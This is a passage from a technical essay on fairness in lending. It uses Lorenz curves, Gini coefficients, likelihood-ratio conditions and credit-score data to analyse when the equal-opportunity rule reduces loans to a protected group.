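utility − λ × Φ(true-positive rate of A − true-positive rate of B)

Φ is a convex function, such as the absolute value or the square, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Their Proposition B.2 shows that as λ rises from zero, the gap shrinks steadily towards zero, and A's true-positive rate moves from its unconstrained value towards its value under the strict rule, without reversing or overshooting. So if the strict rule lowers A's selection rate, a mild penalty either lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

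How gradually the lender reduces the gap depends on the form of the penalty and on the scores. In the 5,000-applicant example, reducing the gap by one percentage point costs the lender $1,400 if it refuses more people in A, and $5,600 if it accepts more people in B. If the penalty is proportional to the gap, the lender changes nothing when the penalty is below $1,400 per point, and makes the full cut of 100 loans in A when it is above that.

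A penalty on the square of the gap has a smoother effect. If the penalty is $35 times the square of the gap in points, the lender leaves a gap of 20 points, and A's selection rate falls from 40 to 39.3 per cent. At $700 times the square, the gap is one point and A's rate is 30.5 per cent, close to the 30 per cent under the strict rule. B's selection rate is 50 per cent throughout.

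## Why inequality inside the group drives the result

Liu and colleagues explain the reversal in one sentence, which puts it down to high inequality inside group A. A remark in their appendix adds that this inequality skews A's true-positive rate. Neither passage defines the inequality, says how much of it the reversal needs, or mentions whether B's own inequality matters. The Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally a population shares its income, can settle all three points. (The derivations and numerical examples below are this text's own, except where a source appears beside them.)

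### The true-positive rate as a point on a curve

A Lorenz curve shows the share of all income that the poorest x% of people receive, for every x from 0 to 100. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* notes that the curve has also been useful outside economics, for example in measuring the diversity of plant populations.

Here, success probability takes the place of income. Let L(s) be the share of a group's expected successes that the least promising fraction s of its members account for. If everyone has the same success probability, the bottom 30 per cent account for 30 per cent of the expected successes, and the curve is a diagonal. The more unequal the probabilities are, the further the curve falls below the diagonal.

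A lender that accepts the top share b of a group rejects the bottom 1 − b, and the people it rejects hold L(1 − b) of the expected successes. So

true-positive rate = 1 − L(1 − b)

The formula also covers a lottery at the cut-off, because the curve is straight across people who have the same success probability.

Epidemiologists already use this quantity, with future patients in place of future repayers. Mauguen and Begg (2016), in *Using the lorenz curve to characterize risk predictiveness and etiologic heterogeneity*, recommend the Lorenz curve for working out how much of a disease will occur in the high-risk segments of a population, which determines how much a screening programme can achieve. Pfeiffer and Gail, in *Two Criteria for Evaluating Risk Prediction Models*, define the "proportion of cases followed" as the share of future patients in a given top-risk share of the population.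 With a calibrated score, this is the true-positive rate at a given selection rate. Their second measure, the inverse of the first, is the share of the population that a programme must follow to include a given share of future patients. Applying the first measure to A and then the second to B gives the transfer function that Liu and colleagues use to match the two groups' true-positive rates.

In terms of the two Lorenz curves, the equal-opportunity rule requires

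L_A(1 − b_A) = L_B(1 − b_B)

Under the rule, rejected applicants account for the same share of expected successes in each group. In the 5,000-applicant example, the lender rejects 70 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B, and those rejected account for 35.7 per cent of each group's expected successes.

On a graph of both curves, equal opportunity requires the two groups' points to be at the same height, while demographic parity requires them to be on the same vertical line. If A's curve is below B's throughout, a horizontal line meets A's curve further to the right, where the rejected share is larger. The equal-opportunity rule therefore selects a smaller share of A, the more unequal group, whatever the groups' average success probabilities, unless it accepts everyone or no one. This does not by itself mean that the rule selects fewer of A than the lender would have selected without it.

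### How unequal A has to be

The reversal requires the unconstrained lender to select a smaller share of A than of B and still reach a larger share of A's good borrowers. Let r_A and r_B be the shares it rejects. Then r_A is larger than r_B, but L_A(r_A) is smaller than L_B(r_B). A Lorenz curve never falls as it moves to the right, so L_B(r_B) is at most L_B(r_A). Putting the two together,

L_A(r_A) < L_B(r_B) ≤ L_B(r_A)

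A's curve must therefore lie below B's at A's rejection share and, by the same argument, at r_B and everywhere between the two. The reversal depends on A's inequality relative to B's, so it cannot occur, even when the protected group is very unequal, if the comparison group is more unequal over that range.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. It compares the two curves at the same rejection share, whereas the lender rejects more of A than of B, and the extra people it rejects in A hold some successes too. To see how much inequality is enough, take the vertical distance between the diagonal and the curve at the rejection share, and call it the depth. It equals (1 − b) − L(1 − b), which is the true-positive rate minus the selection rate. A therefore has the higher true-positive rate exactly when

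depth of A − depth of B > selection rate of B − selection rate of A

The extra depth of A's curve has to exceed the gap in selection rates.

The Gini coefficient, a common summary of the whole curve, is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. It is 0 when everyone is equal and approaches 1 as inequality nears its maximum. *Inequality in genetic cancer risk suggests bad genes rather than bad luck* uses it to compare cancers because it does not depend on how common each cancer is. For a group with only two levels of success probability, the curve has a single corner, and the Gini coefficient equals the depth at that corner.

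In the 5,000-applicant example, the 60 per cent of A whom the lender rejects account for 14.3 per cent of A's expected successes, so A's Gini coefficient is 0.6 − 0.143, or about 0.46. For B it is 0.5 − 0.357, or about 0.14. The difference of 0.31 far exceeds the 0.10 gap in selection rates, so the reversal occurs.

The result does not occur if A's 600 weaker applicants each have a 0.4 chance of repaying instead of 0.1. A is still the more unequal group, with a Gini coefficient of 0.20, and its curve is still below B's at A's rejection share (40 per cent against 48.6). But the difference in depth is only 0.06, less than the gap in selection rates.

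Adding applicants who have no chance of repaying produces a more extreme failure. Suppose that they make up a quarter of A and that the other three-quarters match B exactly. They add nothing to the numerator or denominator of the true-positive rate, so A's rate stays at B's 64.3 per cent, while A's selection rate is only 37.5 per cent. The equal-opportunity rule therefore changes nothing, even though A's Gini coefficient is 0.36, two and a half times B's. The rule takes loans away from A only if the lender would otherwise approve a larger share of A's good borrowers than of B's, and adding applicants who cannot repay does not raise that share.

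### Changing the spread and nothing else

Inequality relative to the mean depends on both the gap between strong and weak members and the group's average. The same gap produces greater relative inequality when the average is lower. The earlier experiment changed both, because raising the chances of A's 600 weaker applicants narrowed the gap and raised A's mean.

We can separate the two by moving A's upper and lower success probabilities, h and l, further apart while keeping its mean at 0.42 and its unconstrained selection rate at 40 per cent. This requires 0.4h + 0.6l = 0.42. A's true-positive rate is then 0.4h/0.42, which reaches B's 64.3 per cent when h is 0.675 and l is 0.25. The next table leaves group B, the break-even point of 0.6 and the group sizes unchanged.

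| Upper level in A | Lower level in A | A's Gini coefficient | A's true-positive rate, unconstrained | A's selection rate, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.267 | 0.22 | 61.9% | 43.8% |
| 0.675 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 64.3% | 40.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.233 | 0.27 | 66.7% | 38.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.167 | 0.36 | 76.2% | 33.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 85.7% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.55 | 95.2% | 27.0% |

In every row, A has 420 expected repayers and gets 400 loans from the unconstrained lender. The rows differ only in how the expected repayers are divided between people above the break-even point and people below it. Once the repayment probabilities above and below that point are further apart than 0.675 and 0.25, A gets fewer loans under the rule. In the last row, the 400 applicants the unconstrained lender would accept are certain to repay, yet under the rule the lender refuses 130 of them.

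Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe the general phenomenon in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. The distribution of probabilities and the threshold together determine every error rate, so two groups with the same mean but different variances will usually have different error rates. Such rates are "infra-marginal", meaning they depend on people far from the threshold as well as those near it. In the table, the lender applies the same standard to both groups throughout, but A's true-positive rate varies by more than 30 percentage points.

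Two groups can have the same average risk but differ widely in how risk is spread among their members. Whittemore (2009), in *Evaluating Health Risk Models*, constructs two populations that both have an average disease risk of 10 per cent and individual risks from 2 to 74 per cent, yet the variance of risk is more than nine times as large in one as in the other. She also gives the smallest and largest possible variance for a population with mean risk m. The variance is zero when everybody has risk m, and it reaches its maximum of m(1 − m) when a share m of the population is certain to have the outcome and nobody else can have it.

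The second extreme also has the largest possible Gini coefficient, which is 1 − m because nobody's chance of repaying can be higher than 1. Group A, with a mean of 0.42, could therefore have a Gini coefficient as high as 0.58, while group B, with a mean of 0.70, cannot exceed 0.30. A group with a lower average can have more of the kind of inequality that drives the result.

The depth of a curve also cannot exceed 1 − m, so the reversal is impossible if the unconstrained gap in selection rates is at least as large as A's overall failure rate. If 90 per cent of A's applicants would repay, the reversal can happen only if the lender's unconstrained selection rate for B is less than 10 percentage points above its rate for A. This test rules out much less when success is rare. *The surprising implications of familial association in disease risk* estimates a Gini coefficient of 0.55 between individuals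 for the lifetime risk of Parkinson's disease, which is about 1 per cent, assuming that risk follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). So 0.46 is not an outlandish figure for a distribution of probabilities, though it would be for loan applicants who nearly all repay.

### A smooth case, with a much smaller effect

Groups with two or three levels make the arithmetic easy, but they can exaggerate the effect. Suppose instead that success probabilities vary continuously and the break-even point is 0.5. A's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. B's follow a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 5, which has a single hump and a mean of about 0.545. Roughly two-thirds of B's members fall between 0.4 and 0.7.

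The unconstrained lender accepts half of A. A's Lorenz curve is L(s) = s², so the rejected half holds a quarter of A's expected successes, and A's true-positive rate is 75 per cent. B's true-positive rate is the share of the group above the cut-off after each member is weighted by their success probability. Statisticians call this weighting size-biasing, and *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) gives a general formula for the resulting distribution. For B, it is a beta distribution with parameters 7 and 5. The lender accepts 62.3 per cent of B, and B's true-positive rate is 72.6 per cent.

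So the conditions for the reversal only just hold. The difference in depth is 0.147 and the gap in selection rates is 0.123. If A is a fifth of the population, the equal-opportunity rule lowers A's selection rate from 50 per cent to about 48.4, raises B's to about 63.2, and gives both groups a true-positive rate of about 73.4 per cent. Even if A's share of the population were close to zero, its selection rate would fall only to 47.6 per cent.

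A's Gini coefficient here is 0.33 and B's is 0.15, so A is more than twice as unequal as B and gets about 3 per cent fewer loans under the equal-opportunity rule than under utility maximisation. Most of the extra inequality offsets A's lower selection rate, and only the rest produces the reversal. But because A now has people just above the break-even point, it gets strictly fewer loans whatever its share of the population.

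### Which kinds of disadvantage allow the reversal

In the smooth case, A has more people than B at the top of the scale. The probability of success is above 0.9 for 10% of A, compared with less than 0.2% of B. A critic could object that A is therefore not really disadvantaged.

But the reversal can occur even when A doesn't have more people at the top. In the 5,000-applicant example, B has a larger share of people above every level from 0.1 up to 0.9. Liu and colleagues call this CDF domination, and they built their miniature example to show that the reversal can still occur under it. This is possible because CDF domination is based on each group's share of people above a given level, whereas the true-positive rate is calculated over successes.

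A stronger form of disadvantage does rule out the reversal. If the share of B with a given score, divided by the share of A with that score, never falls as the score rises, A cannot have the higher true-positive rate at any common cut-off. Economists call this condition the monotone likelihood ratio property. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) says that moving up in this order makes higher values "more likely relative to lower" ones. The proof takes three steps.

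1. Let k be the ratio at the cut-off. At every score above the cut-off, B's share is at least k times A's, and at every score below it, at most k times A's.
2. People with the same score have the same success probability in both groups. So B's expected successes per member are also at least k times A's above the cut-off and at most k times A's below it.
3. B therefore has at least as many selected successes for each rejected success as A does, which means that its true-positive rate is at least as high.

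The 5,000-applicant example fails this test because the ratio rises and then falls. It is zero at a success probability of 0.1, infinite at 0.5, where A has no applicants, and 1.25 at 0.9. If A's weaker applicants move up to 0.5, the ratio rises throughout, from 0.83 at 0.5 to 1.25 at 0.9, and the equal-opportunity rule does increase A's loans. In the smooth case, the ratio rises until a success probability of 5/9 and then falls.

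So a protected group is safe from the reversal if its disadvantage grows steadily with the score, leaving it most under-represented at the top. The group is at risk if it is most under-represented somewhere in the middle, because B then has many people just below the break-even point, and they account for many of the missed successes that lower B's true-positive rate.

### When A is a shifted copy of B

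Corollary 3.5 in Liu and colleagues covers the simplest disadvantage, where everyone in A is worse off by the same amount. It assumes that the two score distributions are identical except that A's is shifted down, and that the chance of repayment is linear in the score.

Such groups have the same absolute spread, but not the same inequality. If B's members each have a success probability d higher than their counterparts in A, and A's mean is m, then

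L_B(s) = (m L_A(s) + d s) / (m + d)

B's curve is a weighted average of A's curve and the diagonal, so it is closer to equality than A's. The equal-opportunity rule must therefore select a smaller share of A than of B, by the horizontal-line argument. Liu and colleagues prove the same result in a lemma by comparing slopes.

The shape of the distribution determines whether the rule also selects fewer members of A than the utility-maximising rule does. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is concave, as it is for a normal curve. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* and *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof* (2025) both state that shifted copies of a density have the monotone likelihood ratio property if and only if the density is log-concave. Shifting a normal curve down therefore never produces the reversal, although it always makes the lower group more unequal relative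 to its mean.

A uniform distribution is also log-concave. Suppose success probabilities are spread uniformly from 0 to 0.8 in A and from 0.2 to 1 in B, the break-even point is 0.5, and A is a fifth of the population. The Gini coefficient is 0.33 in A and 0.22 in B. The unconstrained lender accepts 37.5 per cent of A and 62.5 per cent of B. The true-positive rates are 60.9 per cent for A and 78.1 per cent for B. Equal opportunity raises A's selection rate to about 50.7 per cent, and demographic parity raises it to 57.5 per cent.

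Corollary 3.5 is about the difference between those last two figures. For any selection rate higher than the share of A scoring above A's own mean, there is a range of population shares in which demographic parity selects more of A than that rate and equal opportunity selects less. Here, half of A scores above its mean, so 55 per cent is one such rate. If lending to more than 55 per cent of A would lower the group's average credit score because too many borrowers default, demographic parity would lower the average and equal opportunity would raise it.

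The proof depends on how much the lender gains in B by selecting more of A. To match A's true-positive rate, the lender has to go further down B's list than it would to match A's selection rate. The next applicant in B is then less profitable and offsets less of the lender's loss on the next applicant in A. The lender therefore stops earlier under equal opportunity than under equal selection rates.

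The corollary compares equal opportunity with demographic parity, not with the utility-maximising rule. A shift can produce the reversal when the distribution has two clusters. Suppose that 55 per cent of A has a success probability of 0.1, 5 per cent has 0.45 and 40 per cent has 0.8, while everyone in B is 0.1 higher. With a break-even point of 0.5, the lender accepts 40 per cent of A and 45 per cent of B. But its true-positive rate is 80.5 per cent in A and 77.9 per cent in B, because B's low cluster, which the lender rejects, contains proportionally twice as many good borrowers as A's. If A is a fifth of the population, equal opportunity reduces A's selection rate to 38.7 per cent. The guarantee does not cover these groups because it requires a log-concave density, which has only one peak.

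### Success probabilities, not points

The result depends on inequality in success probabilities, and the spread of raw scores can be a bad guide to that inequality. Suppose that scores of 500, 600, 700 and 800 correspond to repayment probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.98. In one group, half the members score 500 and half score 600. In another, half score 700 and half score 800. Scores span 100 points in each group, but the Gini coefficient of the repayment probabilities is 0.25 in the first group and 0.02 in the second.

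Whether the reversal happens can also depend on how points are converted to probabilities. In the version of Liu and colleagues' example with 80 per cent of A and 90 per cent of B at a score of 5, the reversal requires people who score 1 to be less than four-ninths as likely to repay as people who score 3. This condition holds if the chance of repayment is proportional to the score, because people who score 1 are then a third as likely to repay. If they were half as likely, A's true-positive rate would be lower than B's, even with the same scores.

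The likelihood-ratio test, by contrast, works directly on raw points, because relabelling the scale changes neither the order of the scores nor the ratio of the two groups' shares at each score. If the raw scores of A and B form bell curves of the same width, with A's centred lower, the reversal therefore cannot occur, as long as the same conversion from points to repayment probability applies to both groups and more points mean a better chance of repaying. If A's curve is wider than B's, the ratio falls towards the top of the scale, and the test no longer rules out the reversal.

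Members of a group can also differ greatly in their chance of failure but little in their chance of success. In the group with scores of 700 and 800, the weaker half is five times as likely to default as the stronger half (10 per cent against 2), and the Gini coefficient for default risk is 0.33. But the equal-opportunity rule depends only on each half's share of the group's expected repayers, and those shares are nearly equal.

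## Why scores are more spread out in some groups

A Lorenz curve of success probabilities depends on both the applicants and what the lender knows about them. If group A's calibrated scores are more spread out than group B's, A's members may differ more from one another, or the lender may have better information about them. In a town where half the people will repay a loan and half won't, a lender with no information has to give everyone a score of 0.5, while a lender with perfect information gives half of them a 1 and the rest a 0. Both sets of scores are calibrated and describe the same people, but the first shows no inequality and the second shows the most that is possible with a repayment rate of one half.

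### Spread as a measure of information

Let m be a group's base rate, the share of its members who would succeed, and let p be a member's calibrated score. The scores average m, so their variance is the average of p² minus m².

The quantity p(1 − p) measures how unsure the lender still is about a person with score p. It is zero at a score of 0 or 1, and highest at 0.5. Its average over the group is m minus the average of p², and substituting this into the variance gives

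variance of p = m(1 − m) − average of p(1 − p)

The first term depends only on the base rate, so at a fixed base rate, a calibrated score is more spread out exactly when it leaves the lender less uncertain.

The reversal depends on the whole curve, which a single number like variance can't fully describe. Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, use a stricter comparison. One calibrated score refines another if, for every value v, the people the old score rated v have new scores that average v. The new score may separate these people, but it keeps all the information in the old one. They prove that at every selection rate, the refined score has a true-positive rate at least as high as the original's. Its Lorenz curve therefore lies on or below the original's, which means that with more information about a group, its scores become at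 least as unequal as before.

A lender cannot tell from scores alone why they are more spread out in one group. Garg and colleagues describe two groups, one with scores close to 0 and 1 and the other with scores nearer the middle. People in the second group may be inherently harder to predict, or the lender may have lost more information about them, and telling these explanations apart can be "challenging, if not impossible". Emelianov, Gast and colleagues make the same point in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* about school tests on which boys' and girls' results vary by different amounts. The equal-opportunity rule has the same effect on selection rates whichever explanation is right.

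### Two groups with the same repayment rate

Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size. Half the applicants in each group would repay. In the poorly scored group, half the applicants have a score of 0.4 and half have 0.6. In the perfectly scored group, half have 0 and half have 1. The variance of the scores is 0.01 in the poorly scored group and 0.25 in the other. A default costs the lender twice what a repaid loan earns, so the lender breaks even at a score of two-thirds. Without a constraint, the lender accepts half of the perfectly scored group and nobody from the other.

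The slope method derived earlier gives the effect of the equal-opportunity rule. With 100 applicants in each group, and profit measured in units of what one repaid loan earns, the lender earns 0.5 from the perfectly scored group for each percentage point added to the common true-positive rate. In the poorly scored group, it loses about 0.17 per point while accepting applicants who score 0.6, and 1 per point once it has to accept those who score 0.4. The lender therefore stops raising the rate when it has accepted everyone who scores 0.6, which gives both groups a true-positive rate of 60 per cent.

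The perfectly scored group's selection rate falls from 50 to 30 per cent, and the poorly scored group's rises from zero to 50. The lender refuses 20 people who are certain to repay and makes 50 loans on which it expects to lose money. Its profit falls from 50 to 20.

The rule's supporters hope for this result when the protected group is the poorly scored one. If the protected group is instead the perfectly scored one, it loses two-fifths of its loans, but few people would call it disadvantaged because it already had the higher selection rate.

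A group with more informative scores can also start with the lower selection rate if the break-even point is below the base rate. Less informative scores stay close to the group's average, which is then high enough for a loan, while more informative scores identify people who fall below the break-even point. Suppose half of each group would repay, A's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, B's are spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75, and A makes up a fifth of the applicants.

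| Break-even point | Selection rates of A and B, unconstrained | True-positive rates of A and B, unconstrained | A's selection rate, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% and 90% | 91.0% and 94.5% | 73.8% |
| 0.45 | 55% and 60% | 79.8% and 72.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.6 | 40% and 30% | 64.0% and 40.5% | 26.9% |

At a break-even point of 0.45, A gets fewer loans than B without the rule and even fewer with it, although the two groups repay equally often. The same happens at any break-even point between about 0.354 and 0.5. Below that range the rule gets A more loans, and above it A already gets more loans per applicant than B without the rule. So better information about the protected group can cause the reversal by itself, but only when the break-even point is a little below the base rate.

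### When the protected group has the vaguer score

If the two sets of scores are swapped, so that A's run from 0.25 to 0.75 and B's from 0 to 1, and the break-even point stays at 0.6, the unconstrained lender accepts 30 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B. Equal opportunity raises A's selection rate to about 48 per cent and lowers B's to about 37 per cent. With the scores swapped, no break-even point could give A both a lower selection rate and a higher true-positive rate than B, because A's Lorenz curve is above B's everywhere.

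If the lender makes its score as accurate for A as for B, A's unconstrained selection rate rises from 30 to 40 per cent. Its selection rate under equal opportunity falls from 48 to 40 per cent, because good borrowers in both groups are now approved at the same rate without the rule. But more of A's good borrowers get loans under equal opportunity than before. For every 100 applicants in A, 32 get loans and repay, up from about 30, and 8 default, down from about 18.

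This agrees with the main theorem of Garg and colleagues, which concerns the best selection rule under a fairness constraint. They prove that refining the scores lets the institution reduce the disparity between groups at the same utility, or raise its utility at the same disparity. They conclude that the so-called cost of fairness sometimes results from missing information about one group. The theorem doesn't guarantee a higher selection rate for that group.

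### Noise widens raw estimates and narrows calibrated scores

Noisy scores are compressed only after calibration. In the model that Emelianov and colleagues study, a decision maker sees an estimate of each candidate's quality, which is the true quality plus random noise, and the amount of noise depends on the candidate's group. Noise spreads these raw estimates out. A decision maker who knows how noisy they are will calibrate them by moving each one towards the group's average, and the noisier group's estimates end up closer together.

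Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in B and 2.2 in A. The raw estimates then have a standard deviation of 1.4 in B and 2.4 in A. After discounting, the standard deviations are 0.71 in B and 0.41 in A.

If the groups differ only in noise and fewer than half the candidates can be selected, a decision maker who picks the highest raw estimates selects too few from the group with less noise, because its estimates are rarely extreme, while one who properly discounts noisy estimates selects too few from the noisier group. Both effects reverse when more than half can be selected. Emelianov and colleagues examine rules about selection rates, including demographic parity, rather than equal opportunity. They find that in this setting such a rule never lowers the quality of the people selected from raw estimates, though it can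 lower the quality of those selected from discounted estimates.

### How noisy credit scores are

In credit, the protected group often has the noisier score. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the anonymised credit records of 50 million Americans to data on property, mortgages and demographics. To include rejected applicants, they measured default by serious delinquency on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the two years after the application.

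The AUC measures a credit score's accuracy. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults, and it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was 7 per cent lower for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for applicants in the bottom quarter of incomes.

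Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 variables from credit reports. Fitting a separate model for each group or giving minority applicants more weight did little to close the gap. The main problem was the data, because minority and low-income applicants more often had short or sparse credit histories, or past defaults. These differences explained about half of the gap.

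They also estimated a model of mortgage approval. Banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their record of serving local communities, and this shows how loans to applicants on the margin of approval perform. In the model, the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. Making the scores equally precise would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half.

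Noise of this size does not rule out the reversal, because a low base rate works against it. For a calibrated score,

Gini coefficient = (1 − m) × (2 × AUC − 1)

A perfect score gives a Gini coefficient of 1 − m, as the previous section explained, and the second factor measures where the actual score falls between guesswork and perfection. In group A of the 5,000-applicant example, the AUC is 0.894 and the failure rate is 0.58, so the Gini coefficient is 0.46, as found earlier.

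Suppose the AUC is 0.85 in B and 7 per cent lower, or 0.79, in A. The second factor is then 0.70 in B and 0.58 in A. A still has the higher Gini coefficient if its failure rate is more than about 1.2 times B's. Noisier scores therefore lower the protected group's Gini coefficient, but not necessarily below the comparison group's.

### What a better model does to each group

More informative models spread scores out, but not every group gains. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from machine learning. In a model of the mortgage market, machine learning increased differences in interest rates both between groups and within them. Most of the change came from fitting the relationship between borrowers' other characteristics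 and default more flexibly, rather than from using them as a proxy for race.

Rates are more spread out within groups, as expected from the variance formula when predictions improve. Whether the equal-opportunity rule then becomes worse for the protected group depends on which group's predictions improve more. If B's predictions improve more than A's, B's Lorenz curve falls further and the reversal becomes less likely.

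*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses unusually detailed data from an American online lending platform, covering 79,251 personal loans made in 2019. The lender's model did not use race or gender, but the platform supplied its own estimates of both, inferred from information such as borrowers' names. It withheld its risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same variables. The substitute underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. Returns matched this pattern. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to women returned 9.1 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for men.

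Adding race and gender corrected the errors, though US law would not allow a lender to do this. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, but approvals fell by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rose by 1.5 points for women. A more accurate model can therefore reduce a protected group's selection rate even without a fairness rule.

### When the score underestimates the protected group

So far the scores have been imprecise but right on average. Liu and colleagues also consider a lender that systematically underestimates A's scores. Their Proposition 4.1 shows that such a lender selects too few members of A under both the utility-maximising rule and demographic parity. They argue that fairness rules have more room to help here, so people arguing for those rules should take the possibility of such errors into account.

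For equal opportunity, the proposition needs an extra condition about A's true-positive rate, because underestimating people's chances also changes how many successes the lender expects in the group. Two variations on the 5,000-applicant example show why.

Suppose A's 600 weaker applicants really have a success probability of 0.5, but the lender scores them at 0.1. With accurate scores, equal opportunity would raise A's selection rate from 40 to 52.9 per cent. The mistaken scores make it lower the rate to 30 per cent instead, because the lender doesn't know about most of the good borrowers it is rejecting. At the 40 per cent selection rate, it believes A's true-positive rate is 85.7 per cent when it is really 54.5.

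Suppose instead that the lender scores the weaker applicants correctly at 0.1 but scores the 400 strong ones at 0.7 when the correct score is 0.9. It believes that A's unconstrained true-positive rate is 82.4 per cent, below the real 85.7. Under equal opportunity it selects 31.2 per cent of A, compared with 30 per cent if the scores were accurate, so the underestimate slightly helps A.

Liu and colleagues state their condition as A's actual true-positive rate "dominating" the estimated one. But in this last case the actual rate is higher at every selection rate below 100 per cent, and the lender selects more of A, which contradicts the proposition as stated. The condition seems to need reversing. If A is a small group, the rule sets its selection rate at roughly the level needed to match B's true-positive rate, so the lender selects too few of A when it overestimates A's true-positive rate.

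In the data that Coots and colleagues examined, the lender's errors fit the underestimation assumption for women but not for Black borrowers. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, English and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for race. The paper is a preliminary draft based on linked records for more than 20 million people. Among borrowers with a credit score of 650, about 61 per cent of Black borrowers and 47 per cent of White borrowers became seriously delinquent within four years. The difference was larger at higher scores.

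Simulations by Blattner and Nelson show that noise could produce this pattern without any bias in the score. When scores are noisy, people with high scores turn out closer to their group's average than their scores suggest, and the drop is larger in a group with a lower average. Converting scores into each group's actual repayment rates would therefore lower Black borrowers' success probabilities most at the top of the scale. Yet Bakker and colleagues found that, among borrowers with no later delinquencies, Black people's scores were about 40 points lower on average than White people's. This suggests that a common cut-off on the raw score would miss a larger share of good Black borrowers than of good White borrowers.

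## What credit scores and other data show

The 2003 credit scores used in the original case for the equal-opportunity rule allow a direct check for this effect. They are TransRisk scores from the credit bureau TransUnion, which the Federal Reserve published in a 2007 report to Congress. A person counts as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The data predate the 2008 financial crisis and today's scoring models.

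### Which way the rule moved lending in 2003

The 2016 paper that proposed the rule compared four racial groups. A common cut-off of 620 earned 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit, so a common cut-off on the raw score closely approximates the utility-maximising rule here. The paper plots the other cut-offs and the true-positive rates without printing their values, but the equal-opportunity cut-offs lie between those for profit maximisation and demographic parity, which is enough to show whether the rule raised or lowered a group's cut-off. Black applicants had the lowest selection rate, so demographic parity lowered their cut-off. The equal-opportunity rule must have lowered it too, so more Black applicants would receive loans.

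Liu and colleagues used only the Black and white non-Hispanic groups, weighted 18 and 82 per cent to match the national population. They modelled two lenders. One loses four times as much on a default as it gains from a repayment, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 80 per cent. The other loses ten times as much and breaks even at about 91 per cent.

Their plots show where each rule sets its cut-offs, but the text gives no selection rates or true-positive rates. For the first lender, it compares the equal-opportunity result to a corollary in which that rule selects more of group A than utility maximisation does. It also describes the expected change in Black borrowers' average credit score as "similar" under the two rules. That doesn't reveal how far apart the selection rates were, because the change in average score first rises and then falls as lending expands. For the second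 lender, the text does not compare selection under the two rules at all. Liu and colleagues conclude that some of their theoretical results hold in the data, and they do not name the reversal as one of them. (The code for redrawing the plots is public, in Liu's *delayedimpact* repository.)

### A check on the score distributions

The Federal Reserve's tables are enough to work out the direction for both lenders. They give the percentage of each group in each tenth of the score range, from lowest to highest. The last column below divides the white percentage by the Black percentage.

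| Score decile | White (%) | Black (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 7.8 | 30.1 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 22.5 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 15.6 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 10.6 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 12.7 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 10 (highest) | 12.0 | 1.7 | 7.1 |

The ratio rises across the whole range of scores. This is the monotone likelihood ratio property, which rules out the reversal if people with the same score repay equally often in both groups. The ratio for white and Hispanic people also rises steadily, from 0.52 to 3.0. When the scores are divided much more finely, the Black–white ratio fluctuates at both ends of the scale, but very few successes are at the bottom and very few Black people are at the top.

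Black and white people with the same score did not repay equally often. Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example from a fairness software package, includes part of the repayment data, with scores rescaled from 0 to 100. At a score of 2, 2.1 per cent of Black people and 3.8 per cent of white people avoided default. At 98, the figures were 98.2 and 99.0 per cent.

To see whether such differences could produce the reversal, it helps to rewrite the condition for A to have the higher true-positive rate:

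success rate of rejected A / success rate of rejected B < (successes selected in A / people rejected in A) / (successes selected in B / people rejected in B)

Suppose the lender accepts everyone in the top five deciles, which is 55.0 per cent of white people and 14.6 per cent of Black people. Suppose also that accepted borrowers repay equally often in both groups, an assumption that favours the reversal. The right-hand side is then about 0.14, so the reversal would occur only if rejected Black applicants repaid less than a seventh as often as rejected white applicants. With the cut-off at any other decile boundary, the required fraction would be between a fifth and an eighth.

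Rejected Black applicants have lower scores than rejected white applicants, but that cannot explain so large a difference. If repayment depended only on the score's decile and never fell as the score rose, the ratio of the two success rates would be at least 0.375, and it would be that low only if all the rejected people who would repay were in the fifth decile. Even then, a ratio of 0.14 would require Black people to repay only about 37 per cent as often as white people with the same score. The printed figures for this fraction are 54 per cent at a score of 2 and 99 per cent at 98. It is lower at a score of 0, but almost nobody in either group repays there.

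A lender that converts scores to repayment rates separately for each group, as Liu and colleagues do, would set a slightly higher raw cut-off for Black applicants, which would lower their true-positive rate further. These data therefore make the reversal unlikely at both of the break-even points in that paper. The equal-opportunity rule should instead increase lending to Black applicants or reduce lending to white applicants.

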